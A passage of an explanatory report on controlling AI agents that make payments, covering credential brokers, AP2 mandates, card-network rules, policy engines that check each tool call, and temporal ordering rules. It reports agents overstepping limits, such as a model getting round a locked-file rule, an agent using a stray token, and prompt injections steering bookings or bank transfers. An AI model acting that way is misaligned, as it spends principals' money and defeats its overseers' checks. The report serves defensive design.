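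Spending limits don't solve this, because free resources can be powerful too. An agent with permission for one helper might use four aliases to register four free ones. Refunds can also be misleading, because the agent might keep the credential that came with the refunded service. OAuth can control whether the agent may call the provider's sign-up function, but a token for that function doesn't determine what the agent may do with what the provider sends back.

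Zhu and Wang propose treating an acquisition as a series of steps. The agent proposes the acquisition, and the system reserves any money or other resources needed and sends the request. A broker, which is software outside the agent, then quarantines whatever comes back. The broker's system checks the provider's own records to establish what the new resource can do, rather than what the agent ordered, before deciding whether to activate it. Even after activation, the agent never receives the raw credential. It gets a reference that works only through the broker, which checks each later use against current rules.

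Some of those rules concern combinations of resources. A company might let an agent hold a credential for reading sensitive data or one for publishing to the internet, but never both. Checking each credential separately would miss a violation, because either would be acceptable on its own.

In the researchers' tests, a reference version of the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. When they connected it to MCP and Docker, a program that runs software in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorized request to start a container. The researchers chose these cases themselves, so the results show that the design works as specified. They are weaker evidence of how it would handle unanticipated attacks or how often it would block useful work in a real company.

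The design also depends on information that providers may not supply. Zhu and Wang examined material from five outside sources, divided into 32 units, and found that no single unit contained all the information needed to decide whether to activate a resource. Under their rules, a resource stays in quarantine if information is missing or ambiguous. This is safe, but if a company's providers supply little information, its agents might be able to activate almost nothing.

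The safety proofs assume that every acquisition and later use of a credential passes through the broker. That assumption would not have held at PocketOS, where the agent found a token in a file and sent its request from a command line. A company that adopted the design would also have to keep stray credentials out of the agent's reach and block the agent from connecting directly to outside services.

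## Payment mandates and credentials made for agents

A token for one payment of $8,400 works when the clerk already knows the amount and the account, but often the principal knows neither. The Swiss lawyer Peter Ruggle gives the example of a customer who asks an agent to book "a suitable hotel in Geneva next week for no more than CHF 700". The customer hasn't chosen a hotel or a price, and may be asleep when the agent pays.

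People already authorise future payments through standing orders, but these fix the payee, the amount and the dates. Ruggle argues that the hotel instruction grants authority both to decide on a purchase and to pay for it. He believes Swiss contract law can accommodate this if the mandate is definite enough. He wants it to specify at least a limit for each payment and for the total, an expiry date, a category of goods, and a card or account. Where practical, he would also have it name permitted merchants and places. Software also has to enforce these limits.

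In May 2026, Mastercard and three Swiss partners completed what Ruggle describes as Switzerland's first authenticated purchase by an agent. The agent chose and paid for a booking under controls the customer had set.

### How AP2 records the instruction

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open, voluntary specification for turning such an instruction into signed records that other companies can check. Google announced it in September 2025. In April 2026, the company released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

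The first version of Google's payment protocol, AP2, had separate mandates for the customer's intent, the shopping cart and the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate states what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate states how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

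Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for a purchase the agent has not yet chosen. A closed mandate approves one specific purchase.

To approve a mandate, the customer uses what AP2 calls a Trusted Surface, such as a screen in a phone's wallet app. Ordinary software must run this screen, because a language model might misstate what the customer is about to sign.

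### With the customer present

Suppose the customer keeps the app open while the agent searches. The agent finds a room for CHF 640, and the hotel's system sends a signed record of the room, the price and the terms. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for this booking. The Trusted Surface displays both mandates and signs them after the customer approves with a fingerprint. Each mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the hotel's record. If anyone changed the room or the price, the hash would no longer match.

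The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase. The agent then sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the hotel. The hotel and its payment processor make their own checks before the processor takes the payment. The hotel and the processor then each return a signed receipt.

This is close to ordinary online shopping, and AP2's specification notes that a conventional checkout page can often do the same job.

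### With the customer absent

If the customer wants to leave, the agent drafts open mandates instead. The customer approves them on the Trusted Surface, which signs them. The mandates include the agent's public key, so only that agent can use them. DPoP similarly ties a token to its holder's key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish the task.

Later, the agent chooses a room and obtains the hotel's signed record. It writes closed mandates for that booking and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed mandates together so each recipient can compare what the customer allowed with what the agent chose.

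| Who checks | Customer present | Customer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network if involved | The customer approved this payment | The customer approved the open mandate; the agent it names signed the closed one; the amount, payee and other details meet the conditions |
| Hotel | The customer approved the same room and price that the hotel signed | The agent approved the same room and price; the hotel and room are on the customer's list |
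| Hotel's payment processor | The payment token belongs to this booking | The token belongs to this booking and to the customer's open mandates |

These checks must run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses an AI agent to talk to customers. A recipient must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. It can then return an error that brings the customer back to approve the booking directly.

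AP2 also limits what each company learns. The customer might have listed five hotels, but the agent shows the chosen hotel only its own entry. The wallet sees the amount and the payee but doesn't need to see which room is being booked, so the hotel is the main party checking what the customer is buying, even though it profits from the sale. If the hotel skipped the check, an investigator could find any mismatch later by comparing the two mandates and the receipts.

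How much the customer's signature proves depends on who holds the signing key. AP2 allows an outside issuer, such as the customer's bank, to provide a credential that signs mandates on the customer's phone. It also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after showing the customer the terms. In that case, the hotel and the wallet can rely only on the provider's claim that the customer agreed. A security requirement should therefore specify whose signature is acceptable for a given amount.

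### Writing "a suitable hotel" as conditions

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* for the current version of AP2 defines conditions for merchants, items, prices, payment dates, payment methods and repeated payments, but none for location or quality. A Checkout Mandate identifies acceptable items by their product codes, so to book a hotel, the agent would have to search first and list specific rooms at specific hotels for the customer to approve. A request for a room "next week" is also a problem, because the date condition controls when the payment happens, not when the guest stays.

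One of the documentation's examples has the same difficulty. A customer wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The price limit is easy to encode, but the agent would have to turn the requested location into a list of seats.

Developers can define new conditions, such as a range of check-in dates, by specifying a format and a method for evaluating them. A hotel whose software doesn't know the new condition would have to refuse the mandate. Refusing is safe, but until many hotels supported the same conditions, customers would often have to come back and approve the booking.

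AP2 defines the limit on a payment in the currency's smallest unit, so a limit of CHF 700 is written as 70000. But the documentation's example gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars rather than cents. A company that copied the example could read 70000 as CHF 70,000. Anyone adopting AP2 should test it with a payment slightly above the limit.

AP2 assumes that developers can't reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. Text hidden in a hotel's listing could persuade the agent to book the worst room on the customer's list for CHF 699, and the booking would pass every check. The mandate's conditions cap the customer's loss at CHF 700, provided the agent can use the mandate only once.

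That condition is weaker than it should be. A compromised agent might try to use the same open mandate for two CHF 700 bookings. AP2 prohibits the agent from signing a second closed mandate until it has a receipt rejecting the first, and suggests that deterministic code check each mandate before the agent's key signs it. However, the company that runs the agent has to enforce this. Credential providers and card networks may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A principal who needs a firm limit should choose a wallet that tracks used mandates and blocks a second payment.

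AP2 would also do little to protect against the fraudulent invoice. It identifies a payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website, but has no standard field for a bank account, so a mandate to pay the supplier wouldn't by itself reveal that someone had changed the account number.

### What the other protocols prove

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly establishes which agent is visiting a merchant's website. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes it as a way for merchants to recognise Visa-approved agents and tell them apart from malicious bots. The agent signs its web requests using HTTP Message Signatures, an existing standard, according to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. Visa decides which agents receive the necessary credentials, and VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure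 the AI shopping boom* points out that this makes Visa a gatekeeper.

A recognised agent could still book a hotel that nobody asked for. Visa handles consent and spending limits largely through a separate set of services, Visa Intelligent Commerce. Visa says that each payment in its Agentic Ready programme was linked to a user, verified with passkeys, and to that user's explicit instruction. Visa does not explain in this account of its own programme how anyone tested whether the purchase matched the instruction.

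Mastercard's Agent Pay similarly gives agents payment credentials with limits. Mastercard also developed a framework with Google, called Verifiable Intent, for proving consent. FIDO Alliance (2026) received this framework and AP2 and is using both as starting points for a common standard. Members from Mastercard and Visa, the two largest card networks, chair the group developing the standard, so the two companies will have considerable influence over what counts as proof.

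The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, connects an AI assistant to a shop's checkout. It powered Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, according to EMARKETER's *Visa debuts agentic payment infrastructure as card rails evolve to maintain dominance* (2025). In the launch design, the customer confirmed the order in ChatGPT, and the shop received a payment token restricted to one merchant, a maximum amount and an expiry time. These restrictions limited how the token could be used, but the shop relied on OpenAI for assurance that the customer had agreed to the purchase.

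The x402 protocol is named after the web's status code for "payment required". An online service responds to a request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment, typically in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. This suits small automated purchases, such as paying a few cents to look up hotel prices. The signature proves only that somebody with the wallet's key authorised the payment, so an agent that had stolen the key or ignored its instructions would produce the same proof. AP2 can use x402 as a payment method and adds a record of what the customer allowed.

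| Protocol | Agent's identity | Principal's consent | Spending limit | Payment made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Shows which key may use the mandate; doesn't vouch for the agent | Yes, in a signed mandate | Yes, if the mandate sets one | Yes, in a signed receipt |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, for agents Visa approves | Not by itself | Not by itself | No |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Yes, through the agent's payment credential | Yes, in a signed record | Yes | Yes, through the card network |
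| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Identifies the assistant's provider | On the provider's word | Yes, in the payment token | Yes, through the payment provider |
| x402 | No, only a wallet | No | No, apart from the wallet's balance | Yes |

A hotel that wants to know both who the agent is and what the customer allowed may have to support more than one protocol. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a shopping standard that works with AP2. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that mandates apply only if the business and the agent's platform both support them. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that these three large payment companies are trying to make their systems work together.

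In the ordinary card system, merchants, banks and networks don't routinely exchange information about what a customer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). To address this, EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for card payments, has drafted a framework for shared services where companies could register a customer's instruction, look it up and keep it current, for example as an agent uses up a budget. EMVCo took public comments until 30 September and may leave methods for identifying agents to later publications. Rai's *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (2026) reports that an executive at the payment company Juspay said at an October panel that the industry was still working out what information has to accompany a payment.

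### What the card networks require of agent providers

The networks' rules bind companies through contracts, so they have more force than a voluntary specification such as AP2. Visa released a framework for agent payments on 18 April, according to Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*. A legal briefing on Mondaq summarises what Visa requires of the companies that let people pay through agents:

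- They must register with Visa.
- They must verify and authenticate the user's instruction.
- They must enforce controls that match what the user delegated.
- They must keep records, including details of each transaction.

For the hotel booking, the provider would have to confirm that the instruction came from the customer, block a payment of CHF 750, and keep evidence of both the instruction and the payment. These requirements are less helpful for the word "suitable" in the instruction, because the briefing mentions no test for whether a provider's controls match a vague instruction.

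Visa's developer documentation describes an onboarding step that uniquely identifies a company before it can request card tokens for agents. Visa's main rulebook governs the financial institutions in its network, so an agent provider would presumably face many of the rulebook's requirements through contracts with those institutions. Visa says the rulebook's public edition leaves out certain details about network security, so outsiders can't rely on it for a complete list of what an agent provider must do.

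Mondaq's briefing says that Mastercard has also issued rules or guidance, but describes only Visa's requirements. Both networks aim to make users define more precisely what they are delegating. A provider that follows the rules is probably protected from network fines, but customers could still bring claims against it.

### A valid signature on the wrong hotel

Suppose the agent books a non-refundable room near the airport for CHF 690. The customer has meetings in the city centre and would have paid CHF 695 for a refundable room there. The hotel is on the approved list, the price is within the limit and every signature is valid.

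Ruggle describes a similar case in which an agent buys a fixed airline ticket for CHF 440 when a flexible one cost CHF 445. He argues that the customer authorised the payment even though the agent may have chosen badly. A mandate can show whether the agent was allowed to pay, but judging the choice requires other evidence of what the customer wanted. Mondaq's briefing describes a connecting flight that meets all the customer's stated conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The customer never mentioned connection times because any sensible person would know the ticket had to be usable.

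American Express faces the same limit. On 13 October it published Intent Intelligence, a framework that records the customer's instructions before the agent buys anything. The customer approves the recorded terms, and according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, those terms determine what the agent's payment credential can do. The company also plans to protect cardholders from charges caused by agent errors. But it warns that claims may fail where the customer's intent is subjective, such as "best" or "really nice", according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). "Suitable" would probably count as subjective too. Intent Intelligence had no live integrations when it was published, so nobody knows yet how Amex will decide such claims.

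AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the customer wants, so a mandate can be wrong before anyone signs it. For example, "no more than CHF 700" could mean the whole stay or each night, and the agent has to pick one when it drafts the mandate. The Trusted Surface gives the customer a chance to notice the wrong reading. If the customer approves without looking, they sign a mandate that contains the agent's mistake, and the signature becomes evidence that they agreed to it.

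An agent provider can reduce these disputes by asking the customer for details that software can check, such as the nights of the stay, the distance from an address and whether the room must be refundable. But each question makes the agent less convenient, and the agent will still have some discretion. The provider should therefore also keep the customer's original words, for which AP2's mandates have no standard field. Without them, a reviewer would see a valid booking for CHF 690 but not that the customer had asked for somewhere suitable.

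## Checking each call before it runs

A mandate or a scoped token limits what an agent may do, but software still has to check each tool call against those limits. The easiest place to put a rule is the agent's prompt, the text that tells the model how to behave. A company could write "never pay an account that an employee has not verified" and rely on the model to comply.

### Why a rule in the prompt is not enforcement

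FINOS describes a policy that appears only in the prompt as "guidance, not enforcement". The model usually follows the policy, but nothing blocks a call that violates it.

Rules in the prompt help, but they don't prevent every forbidden call. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with requests designed to make it break policies such as a limit on transfers. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent made forbidden calls in over 98% of these tests. With the policy, it still did so in 13% to 15% of them, and it also refused about 9% of harmless requests. Every forbidden call used a permitted tool, so blocking forbidden tools would not have prevented any of them.

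The effect of a written rule also depends on the model. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tested three models on a coding task with locked files. A written rule against changing those files ended violations by GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Kimi K3 still tried to get around the lock in 13 of 100 tests, once after acknowledging the rule. A company that relies on prompt rules would have to retest them whenever it changed the model.

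### From tool call to decision

The alternative is to make every call pass through an enforcement point. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one such design, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and its limits, such as $5,000 per payment. Before each tool call, the software that runs the agent pauses and sends the call to a policy engine, a program that applies the rules. The model doesn't control this pause, so text that persuades the model to request a payment doesn't switch it off.

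The enforcement point should then normalise the arguments by converting them to one standard form. A model might write the invoice amount as `8400` or `"8,400.00"`, and the account number with or without spaces. If the enforcement point and the bank interpret a value differently, the check approves one payment and the bank makes another. FINOS raises the same problem with files, and advises firms to ensure the object checked is the object used. For a payment, the enforcement point should send the bank the normalised values it checked.

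Next, the policy engine evaluates the rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines a deterministic gate as a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, with no language model involved in the decision.

The engine can allow the call, refuse it, or escalate it by holding it until a person decides. Uchibeke's specification includes escalation, but the reference software did not yet implement it in March 2026. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents that includes a confirmation step.

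*Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that reports a refused call to the agent so that the agent can correct it without interrupting the user. But FINOS warns that detailed refusals can reveal the policy to an attacker. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent a short reason, such as "recipient not approved", log the details, and limit retries.

Finally, the enforcement point records the call, the decision, the reason and the time somewhere the agent can't alter. Excluding network time, the hosted version took a median of 53 milliseconds to decide in Uchibeke's tests, a trivial delay when paying an invoice.

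### A default-deny policy for the invoice

Under a default-deny policy, the agent may do only what a rule permits. This short algorithm adapts the one in *Before the Tool Call*:

```
check(call):
  if the agent's permission is not active:   REFUSE
  if no policy covers this tool:             REFUSE
  normalise the arguments
  look up the facts the policy needs
  if an argument or a fact is missing:       REFUSE
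  if any required condition is false:        REFUSE
  if any approval condition is true:         ESCALATE
  otherwise:                                 ALLOW

on any error or timeout:                     REFUSE
record every decision before acting on it
```

The order matters. Required conditions come before approval conditions, so a manager's approval cannot override a firm limit.

The final safeguard is a rule for what happens when the gate itself crashes. The software in *Reason Less, Verify More* lets the original call run, to avoid blocking legitimate work. This is known as failing open. It may be acceptable for looking up a balance, but if the gate crashed while checking a payment, the payment could run without that check.

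The invented company might use this policy for `create_payment`:

| Condition | Source of the fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The currency is US dollars and the amount is above zero and at most $20,000 | The normalised call | Refuse if false |
| The account is on the supplier's verified list | Supplier database, which the agent cannot edit | Refuse if false |
| The invoice exists, is unpaid and matches the amount | Accounting system | Refuse if false |
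| The amount is over $5,000 | The normalised call | Escalate if true |

The $84 electricity bill meets the conditions and goes through without delay. The $8,400 payment to the new account fails because nobody has verified that account. If an employee confirms the account and adds it to the list, the agent can try again. The call then goes to a manager because it exceeds $5,000.

This policy checks one payment at a time, so it doesn't limit the total that the agent pays in a day. It also doesn't verify that the employee phoned the supplier before adding the account. That check requires an ordering rule.

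### Where to put the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues identify six places for a check. Each can use different information, and none is sufficient for every purpose.

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | The tool's name and arguments | Calls that take another route |
| In the software that runs the agent | The task, earlier steps and helper agents | Agents that run on other software |
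| In a wrapper around one tool | That tool's arguments | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| At a gateway or tool server | The service, the record and the credential | The task, and whether hostile text prompted the call |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and network connections | The business purpose of a call |
| At the service itself, such as the bank | The final request | Who is behind the credential, and what they wanted |

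A check at the bank is harder to bypass than one close to the model, but it can use less information about the task. For example, the bank doesn't know whether the invoice is genuine. The company could therefore run the full policy at a gateway and also ask the bank to enforce a simple cap, which would still apply if the gateway failed.

How well the checking software is built matters as much as where it runs. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested several checks against 33 attack variants that worked on an unprotected agent. A naive check let 18 through, a hardened one let 6 through, and one based on capabilities, the approach Hardy preferred after the Tymshare incident, let 1 through. All three would satisfy a requirement that specified only that every call be checked.

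### The APort Vault experiment

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) compares the same payment agent with and without an external check. The attempts to mislead the agent came from a public competition with a $6,500 prize pool, held between March and August 2026. Participants tried to talk an agent at a simulated bank into sending money to recipients its policy didn't allow. They made 4,371 usable attempts, almost all in one week of March.

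Uchibeke then replayed the attempts against 14 models from eight developers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Some replays used only the participant's last message, and others used all the participant's messages in order. In one condition, the simulated bank received every transfer the model requested. In the other, a policy engine based on the Open Agent Passport checked each transfer first. The model, its prompt and its settings were the same in both conditions.

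The competition had five levels. Levels 2 to 4 are the useful test because their policies allowed payments to one to three recipients and forbade the rest. Level 1 allowed payments to anyone, so a check had no recipients to block, and Level 5 allowed no payments, so a working check would block them all.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed replays | 76,842 | 69,297 |
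| Replays with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Replays with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Replays with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

Some replays with the check are missing, mostly for three of the models, so the totals differ and the mix of models could have affected the result. To rule this out, Uchibeke compared 68,970 pairs of replays matched by model, attempt and form of replay. There were 105 payments to forbidden recipients without the check and none with it. The models requested payments about equally often without the check (25,362 times) and with it (25,420 times), so the check did not work by making the models more cautious.

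The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 competition sessions behind these replays, and 67 came from a single session. They are therefore not independent, and the failure rate without the check, about 1 in 550, depends heavily on what a few participants happened to try. Finding no failures with the check is also limited evidence, since a rare failure might not appear in 790 sessions.

If the software compares each payment's recipient with a list and refuses anyone who isn't on it, zero forbidden payments should get through unless the software has a bug or can be bypassed. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes such a zero from its own external check as "a correctness result, not a robustness estimate". The check stopped every deletion outside the agent's permitted scope, but agents still deleted files within that scope in 31 of 42 trials of misuse.

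The setting was simple. No real money moved, and the agent had one tool for sending money. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that researchers usually test external checks on a fixed set of attacks. The Vault replays have this weakness because a recorded attempt can't adapt after a refusal, as a live attacker could.

Uchibeke also has a commercial interest in the result, as the founder of APort Technologies, which develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the study alone. The study is easier to trust because software counted the outcomes from the transfers themselves, and most of the data and the analysis script are public. However, the engine in the study required an extra code at Level 4 that the published policy does not enforce, so the Level 4 result applies to a slightly stricter check than the published one.

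In an earlier paper, Uchibeke reported a larger difference from the live competition, where 74.6% of attempts succeeded at Level 1 and none at Level 5. Both levels had the check, but the Level 1 policy allowed almost everything and the Level 5 policy allowed nothing. The replay study is better evidence of the check's effect because it holds the policy level constant and removes only the check.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect with different software. In *NOMOS*, they tested a customer service agent for a simulated airline, with the airline's policy in the agent's prompt. Without an external check, 66.3% of the calls that changed something broke the policy, compared with 2.6% with the check. The 66.3% figure falls to 36.8% under a looser reading of the rule about customer confirmation. In a retail test, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with the check.

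### What the permitted payments leave open

In the Vault study, 25,370 replays still ended in a payment with the check in place. Nearly all were at Level 4, where the prompt told the agent to process documented transfers to one approved recipient and the account history showed earlier transfers to that recipient. An agent that made such a payment at a participant's request was following its instructions. The policy engine refused only 187 of the 25,640 transfer requests it checked at Levels 2 to 4, including 148 refused because the recipient was forbidden.

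These payments show that the check didn't reach zero by blocking everything, but they may still have been improper. Every request came from someone trying to get money out of the bank, and Uchibeke did not assess whether the requester was entitled to the payment or whether its stated purpose was real. In an actual company, the same check would allow a payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

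Yu and colleagues tested their check in a simulated bank. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account in 288 tests. In 8 of those tests, however, the policy permitted an unwanted payment from the agent to someone the customer had paid before.

The Vault study also can't show how often the check would refuse legitimate payments, because it included no ordinary customers. In Yu and colleagues' banking tests without attacks, the agent completed 79.2% of tasks without the check and 70.8% with it. There were only 16 different tasks, so the true drop could be much larger or close to zero. In one task, the agent had to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill. The check blocked the payment because the customer had neither named that account nor paid it before. An accounts-payable agent would face the same problem with every new supplier, so the company needs a quick way for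 employees to verify accounts.

### What model training adds

Developers can train models to resist hostile instructions and decline suspicious requests. This makes a model less likely to obey an attacker, and external checks limit what happens when it still does. Surapani and colleagues treat training as a complement to these checks. They argue that a failure rate of a few percent is too high for irreversible actions, because an attacker can keep trying.

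In the Vault results, five of the 14 models made no payments to forbidden recipients even without the check, and no single attempt at Levels 2 to 4 succeeded against more than five models, so switching models might defeat a known attack. But Uchibeke argues that a modest competition doesn't show what a determined attacker could do. A company that relied on a good model instead of the check would also have no guarantee that the model's next version would behave the same way, whereas a list of permitted recipients stays in force when the model changes.

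The Level 1 results are the best argument for training. The policy at that level allowed payments to anyone, so the model's judgement was the main protection. Between 0% and 42.4% of attempts led to a payment, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0% partly because a filter at its provider blocked some of the prompts, but the range is still wide. A company that must leave its agent some discretion has good reason to choose a model with sound judgement.

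A second trained model can also help enforce rules that nobody has turned into code, such as "don't pay for anything that looks like a personal expense". Shang and colleagues trained one to compare proposed calls with a written policy. It let about 8% of violations through, fewer than the agent did when it relied on the policy in its own prompt. A $20,000 limit doesn't need such a model, and Shang and colleagues note that where complete executable checks exist, they can enforce the policy directly.

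### How the check fails

**The policy can be wrong.** *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since software will apply a bad rule as reliably as a good one. The sample refund policy in *Before the Tool Call* limits the amount, currency and reason for a refund, but not who receives it. If the payment service didn't restrict refunds to the original buyer, an agent could send a refund to a stranger without breaking the policy.

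Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules and found structural defects in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything, but it also blocked the tools the agent used for authentication, so no conversation could start. People notice that kind of mistake quickly because work stops, but a rule that permits too much can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

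A company should test a policy on both legitimate and fraudulent calls. It could run last year's legitimate payments through the rules to see which ones they refuse, then run invented frauds to see which ones they allow. Yu and colleagues used recorded conversations to test for wrongful refusals and found a rule that would have refused 95.9% of legitimate calls to one tool.

**The agent can have another route.** Suppose the accounts-payable agent also controls a browser that is logged in to the bank. It could fill in the bank's payment form without calling `create_payment`, so a check on that call would not run. The PocketOS agent used this kind of route. FINOS says firms should count a check as enforcement only if the agent cannot alter, restart or bypass it. This excludes a tool server that the agent starts or configures. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) examines the related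 weakness of keeping the policy in a file that the agent can edit.

Only the enforcement point should hold the bank credential, and the agent should have no direct connection to the bank, as with Zhu and Wang's broker. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes another system that leaves no secrets on the agent's computer. An auditor can test this setup by trying to pay from the agent's computer through the browser, the command line and every other installed tool, and confirming that every attempt fails.

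**The facts a check uses can be false.** The invoice policy relies on the verified list, so if a fraudster tricks an employee into adding an account, the check will approve payments to it. The danger is greater when the model supplies the facts. Surapani and colleagues note that a rule may depend on information produced by the same model it is supposed to control. In the refund example, if the agent fills in the reason code, the policy engine can confirm that the code is permitted but not that the reason is true.

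Some systems have a language model write the policy from the user's request. Sapien does this before the agent starts work, so the agent hasn't yet read any hostile text. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested Progent, which updates its policy as the conversation continues. Long conversations are often replaced with summaries to save space, and the summary can end up where the policy generator expects the user's request. After that happened, attacks succeeded in 31 of 100 tests with Progent and 33 of 100 with no defence.

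For the invoice, the enforcement point should itself look up the account in the supplier database and ignore any claim from the agent that someone has verified it. Neither the agent nor any helper agent that reads the supplier's email should have permission to edit that database.

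## Rules about the order of actions

An ordering rule permits an action only if certain other actions have, or have not, happened before it. Without such a rule, a hurried employee could add a supplier's account to the verified list, intending to phone the supplier later, and the payment would still go through. To apply the rule, the enforcement point needs the trace, which is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls and their results.

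### Permitted calls in a forbidden sequence

An accounts-payable agent might have permission to email suppliers and to read payroll files, which it needs for tax payments. Both permissions are sensible, but an agent that reads the payroll files and then sends an email could be leaking salaries. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) uses the similar example of a policy that bars a program from sending messages after it has read a file.

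Order also matters when one step establishes a fact that another step relies on. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a simulated customer asked a shop's agent to return a camera and gave an order number. The shop's policy required the agent to confirm the customer's identity first, but the agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details. This happened even though DynaGuard, a language model that compares an agent's actions with a written policy, was checking the agent. Looking up orders is a routine part of this agent's job, and the call was wrong only because the agent hadn't yet confirmed who was asking.

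A monitor can sometimes enforce a rule without searching the whole trace. In Schneider's example, it only needs to record whether the program has read a file. He represents the monitor as an automaton, a simple machine that moves between states as events occur. The automaton starts in a state that allows every action. When the program reads a file, the automaton moves to a second state that blocks the program from sending messages.

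The company could likewise flag suppliers in its database as "verified since the last change". The enforcement point would look up the flag like any other policy state. This is simple and fast, but every system that can change a supplier's details has to clear the flag when it does so.

### Six types of rule

| Type | Example | Can refusing a call enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prior step required | Pay a changed account only after an employee has confirmed it by phone | Yes |
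| Forbidden step in between | Don't pay if the supplier's details have changed since the employee confirmed them | Yes |
| Different parties for different steps | The employee who confirmed the account may not approve the payment | Yes |
| Minimum delay | Accept a phone confirmation only if the number has been on file for at least 30 days | Yes |
| Single use of an approval | An approval for one $8,400 payment doesn't permit a second one | Yes |
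| Duty to act afterwards | After paying a changed account, notify the supplier at its old email address within 24 hours | No |

A rule that requires a different party for each step has to compare people rather than logins, because one employee may have two. It should also count a clerk, the clerk's agent, and that agent's helper as one party. Otherwise, the clerk could confirm an account and have the agent approve the payment.

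The 30-day delay protects against a fraudster who changes a supplier's phone number one week and its bank account the next. The enforcement point should measure the delay with its own clock and records, since the agent could supply a wrong date. The company also needs an exception for a supplier that really has changed its number, with the change confirmed by, for example, a visit or a letter to the supplier's registered address.

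To ensure that an approval is used only once, the system has to mark it as used before sending the payment. If the system waited for the bank's reply, the agent could use the same approval to send another payment in the meantime. The system also needs further protection against simultaneous requests, and the approval has to identify the payment it covers.

### The invoice as a trace

Four events matter for the $8,400 invoice. The supplier's details change, an employee verifies the new account through a separate channel, a manager approves the payment, and the agent requests it. The rule in plain words is:

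*The agent may pay an invoice only if a manager has approved that payment to that account, an employee verified the account before the approval, and the supplier's details have not changed since the verification.*

Past-time temporal logic can express this precisely. It is a form of logic for statements about what has happened so far. The operator needed here is "since", written S. The statement "P S Q" is true if Q happened at some point and P has been true at every step after that point. The rule becomes:

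```
pay(i, s, a, m) →
    ¬change(s) S ( approve(i, s, a, m) ∧ ( ¬change(s) S verify(s, a) ) )
```

The letters stand for the invoice, supplier, account and amount, and a letter must have the same value wherever it appears. The arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The innermost brackets require that, at the time of approval, someone had verified the account and nobody had changed the supplier's details since that verification. The rest requires that nobody has changed them since the approval. The formula must be true at every step of the trace.

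The next table applies the rule to three traces. The numbers 4471 and 9026 are the last digits of two accounts.

| Step | Correct order | Approval too early | Change after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account changes to 4471 | Account changes to 4471 | Account changes to 4471 |
| 2 | Employee verifies 4471 | Manager approves $8,400 to 4471 | Employee verifies 4471 |
| 3 | Manager approves $8,400 to 4471 | Employee verifies 4471 | Manager approves $8,400 to 4471 |
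| 4 | Agent requests payment to 4471 | Agent requests payment to 4471 | Account changes to 9026 |
| 5 | | | Agent requests payment to 4471 |
| Result | **Allow** | **Refuse** | **Refuse** |

In the correct order, both conditions hold at step 4, so the payment goes through.

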